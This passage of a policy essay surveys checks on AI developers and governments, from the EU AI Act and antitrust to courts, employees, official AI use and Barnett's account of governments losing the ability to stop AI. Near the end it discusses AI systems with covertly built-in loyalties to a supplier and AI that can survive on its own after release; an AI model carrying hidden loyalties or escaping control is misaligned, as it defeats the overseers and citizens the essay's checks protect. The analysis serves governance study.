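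The EU's AI Act goes further: under its timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and have dangerous ones restricted or withdrawn in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for a company earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate all year. These powers are only a few months old, and a developer could avoid them by leaving the European market, though it would lose a great many customers.

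Whether the laws cover a model depends partly on how much computation went into training it. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶ calculations. According to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would fall outside that definition, though a developer that has trained any model above the threshold must still publish its general risk framework. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is less likely to miss a leading model, but it too will gradually become less effective as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a capable model.

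Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written before he joined OpenAI, argues for regulating companies instead of individual models. The rules would then cover a company's internal models, research practices and security, and wouldn't become obsolete whenever training methods changed.

Ball would leave much of the work to private certifiers that the government licenses and oversees. A developer that met a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Joining would be optional, but a developer that left would lose this protection. Several certifiers could compete, which should help the standards keep up with the technology.

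Competition between certifiers can lower standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose which agency rated their bonds, and agencies that gave generous ratings won business. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government willing to revoke the licence of a certifier that the largest companies like. Victims of misuse would also lose a way to get compensation, so the certifier's standards would have to prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits does now.

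### Competition policy as a limit on political power

Carvalho thinks competition authorities will be among the most important checks on AI companies. Since the 1970s and 1980s they have mostly asked whether a merger would harm consumers, for example by raising prices. He thinks this focus makes sense when no company can threaten democracy. The 2020 merger of Sprint and T-Mobile, for example, risked raising Americans' phone bills but didn't threaten their democracy.

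Carvalho wants antitrust law to return to an older purpose. Senator John Sherman, who wrote the American antitrust law of 1890, argued that a country that would not accept a king in politics should not accept one over the production and sale of necessities. Under Carvalho's proposal, regulators would consider both a person's or company's share of each market and how much of the whole economy they control.

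The usual measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500, and if two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750. But if an AI company buys a power supplier, a shipping line and a newspaper, the index doesn't change in any of those markets.

Carvalho illustrates the problem with a pyramid. Someone buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The person at the top controls 111 companies with a combined value of $300 billion. Their share of the profits is 51% in the first layer, about 26% in the second and 13% in the third, or 30% overall. Carvalho therefore proposes measuring networks of ownership and supply to show who could direct what.

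Competition authorities can see inside companies when they investigate, and with a court's support they can block a merger or break up a firm. They are much less able to stop a company that grows by building better AI, because it may never need to buy another company. Carvalho also warns them not to punish success or discourage innovation. He expects the AI industry's spending on lobbying and lawyers to be the biggest obstacle to such policies, and thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite to get them adopted.

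### Voters, courts and employees

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, but strong AI legislation has become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it.

Local ballots on data centres had more direct effects. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states, nearly all of which went against the industry. The refusal was real but limited. According to Capital B, opponents were worried about utility bills, water and air pollution. A company that can't build in one town can still build in another, and voters learned nothing about how it uses its computers.

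Courts can pass all four tests. A judge can make a company hand over documents, forbid what it is doing and punish it for disobeying. Two lawsuits filed in November are still at an early stage. California is suing OpenAI over July's break-in at Hugging Face, which the state says better safeguards would have prevented (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Public Citizen and other nonprofits want a court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings.

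Courts are better at compensating people for a known harm than at preventing one that has not happened yet. In an earlier case, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, years after the copying. The amount equals about eight days of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Employees can act as a check on AI developers because they see things outsiders can't and the companies still need them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not threaten any action themselves.

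Employees can put strong pressure on a developer by threatening to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to quit. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees had more power than the board that was supposed to oversee the company, but they used it to remove a check. Employees' leverage will also shrink as AI takes over their work. At Anthropic, AI already writes over 90% of the code.

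| Check | Can they see inside? | Can they say no? | Can they enforce it? | Can the developer remove them? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Partly | Through four directors | By replacing directors | Possibly | No clear public test |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | No | No | Yes | Access granted |
| White House Accord | Not yet | No | No | Yes | A promise |
| Export controls | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Two models withdrawn |
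| California's law | Through reports and whistleblowers | No | Small fines for breaking the rules | Only by lobbying | In force |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on demand | Yes | Yes, within the EU | By leaving the market | Powers are new |
| Courts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Payments for past harm |
| Local ballots | No | Yes, to construction | Yes | By building elsewhere | Projects restricted |
| Employees | Yes | Yes, if they act together | By refusing to work | By automating their jobs | Reversed a board's decision |

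### When the government is the danger

The strongest checks in the table belong to governments. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* observes that AI policy usually assumes the executive branch will provide the expertise and oversight. But heads of government could use AI to seize or entrench power, and a law that strengthens their control over developers may make that easier.

Rozenshtein describes how this could happen in the United States without a coup or superintelligence. He calls the result the "unitary artificial executive", after the constitutional theory that all executive power belongs to the president personally. Courts have increasingly accepted the theory, but one person can't supervise nearly 3 million employees in about 400 agencies. Officials delay, misunderstand or quietly resist orders. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks this practical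 limit has restrained presidents more than the constitution has.

AI could remove the limit on how many agency decisions a president can supervise. A government could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check every memo and recommendation against the president's views. The president could in effect weigh in on every wetlands permit and food label while reviewing only a sample of the decisions. An early step came in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their future. Meta could not have refused this use because Llama 2 is an open-weight model.

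Four other changes would give such a president more to control:

- AI-enabled attacks could make emergencies permanent, and with them the president's emergency powers.
- Automated surveillance could allow officials to enforce every law against everyone. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases.
- The government could flood the public with personalised messages. The First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech.
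- Secret military AI could act within seconds, before Congress knew anything about it, for reasons that even its operators couldn't explain.

Rozenshtein is more convincing about what the law would permit than about how well the technology would work. Sorting emails is much simpler than running a department, and a government can buy good AI and still fail to act on its results. Courts have also sometimes stopped presidents in emergencies, as he acknowledges. But the June withdrawal fits his account well, because the administration acted quickly, cited security, and has kept its testing framework secret.

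Replacing officials with AI would also remove people who can refuse orders or leak information. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, which Rozenshtein co-wrote, points out that the law protects officials who refuse to break it, that a later administration could prosecute those who do break it, and that many officials have their own moral limits. An AI system would have none of these reasons to resist, and its developers would probably train it to obey the president unless the law required otherwise.

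### Checks on official AI

Congress could require the executive branch to get its approval before using highly capable AI. LawAI argues that choosing such a system could matter at least as much as choosing a department head, whom the Senate must confirm. Requiring approval would also help with dangers that nobody thought to ban in advance. Rozenshtein's other suggestions include ending emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them, creating an independent inspector general for AI, and giving Congress and the courts their own technical experts.

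A president could veto most of these laws, interpret them narrowly or classify the systems they cover. The laws have a better chance of passing when a president is about to leave office and neither party knows who will inherit the powers. Congress also controls spending, and could refuse to pay for systems that fail an independent inspection.

Purchasing rules are a practical place to start because governments already use them to influence AI. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* describes a memo directing agencies to get enough information from suppliers to ensure that models meet the administration's "Unbiased AI" principles. A contract could just as easily require that a model refuse illegal orders and keep records that the president can't delete. But an administration can also use contracts to push its own views into the models it buys.

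Governments could also buy AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, so that no single company could secretly control a whole army or civil service. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. Using three suppliers instead of one cuts the chance that every system is compromised from 5% to about 1 in 8,000, but raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 5% to 14%. This therefore helps only if the uncompromised systems would notice a plot and resist it, and makes things worse if they would stand aside. Using several suppliers also offers no protection against a president whom all the systems obey.

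Carvalho suggests choosing some decision-makers by lot, as ancient Athens did and many countries still do for juries. This check would be harder to capture because an AI company or a president can't cultivate people for years without knowing who they will be. Citizens chosen this way would lack expertise and might rely on AI to explain the evidence, so they would need advisers independent of both the government and the companies. They might do best at simple but important decisions, such as whether an emergency should continue.

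### How governments could lose the ability to say no

Governments may lose the power to stop AI developers even if they want to keep it. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what could cause this. It starts from a plan in which countries ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would help developers get around the limit, and inspect each other.

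Such a plan is feasible only while dangerous AI is hard to build. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A country can find the large data centres needed for training far more easily than it can find every small cluster that could run a stolen copy. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copies remain.

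Barnett describes 15 ways that governments could lose the option. He classes four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible:

| How easily could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; lack of credible enforcement |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; spread of chip manufacturing; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; conflict or shifting alliances |
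| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new and more efficient kinds of AI; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive on its own |

Limits on training computation become harder to enforce over time because algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would then need about 10²⁵ in two years at the slowest rate and fewer than 3 × 10²² at the fastest. To keep restricting the same ability, a limit would have to fall just as quickly, until it covered computers that nobody could track.

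The most disputable claim in Barnett's list is that companies' influence is reversible. A legislature can restrict lobbying today, but doing so would be much harder if the state came to rely on a few AI companies for its revenue, defence and administration. Barnett himself expects growing dependence on AI to be difficult to undo.

Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting before the evidence is clear. He says governments should locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and make developers disclose their models' abilities and any incidents. He also says they should keep chip manufacturing concentrated and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He wants the United States and China to start exchanging information now, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections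 of nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other.

Most of these steps would be cheap, and they don't commit anyone to a pause, but some would concentrate power further. If chips stayed in a few large data centres, small organisations would remain dependent on the companies that own them. A government would also know where to find nearly all the computing power in the country, and could use that knowledge to shut down its opponents' AI just as easily as to stop a dangerous project.
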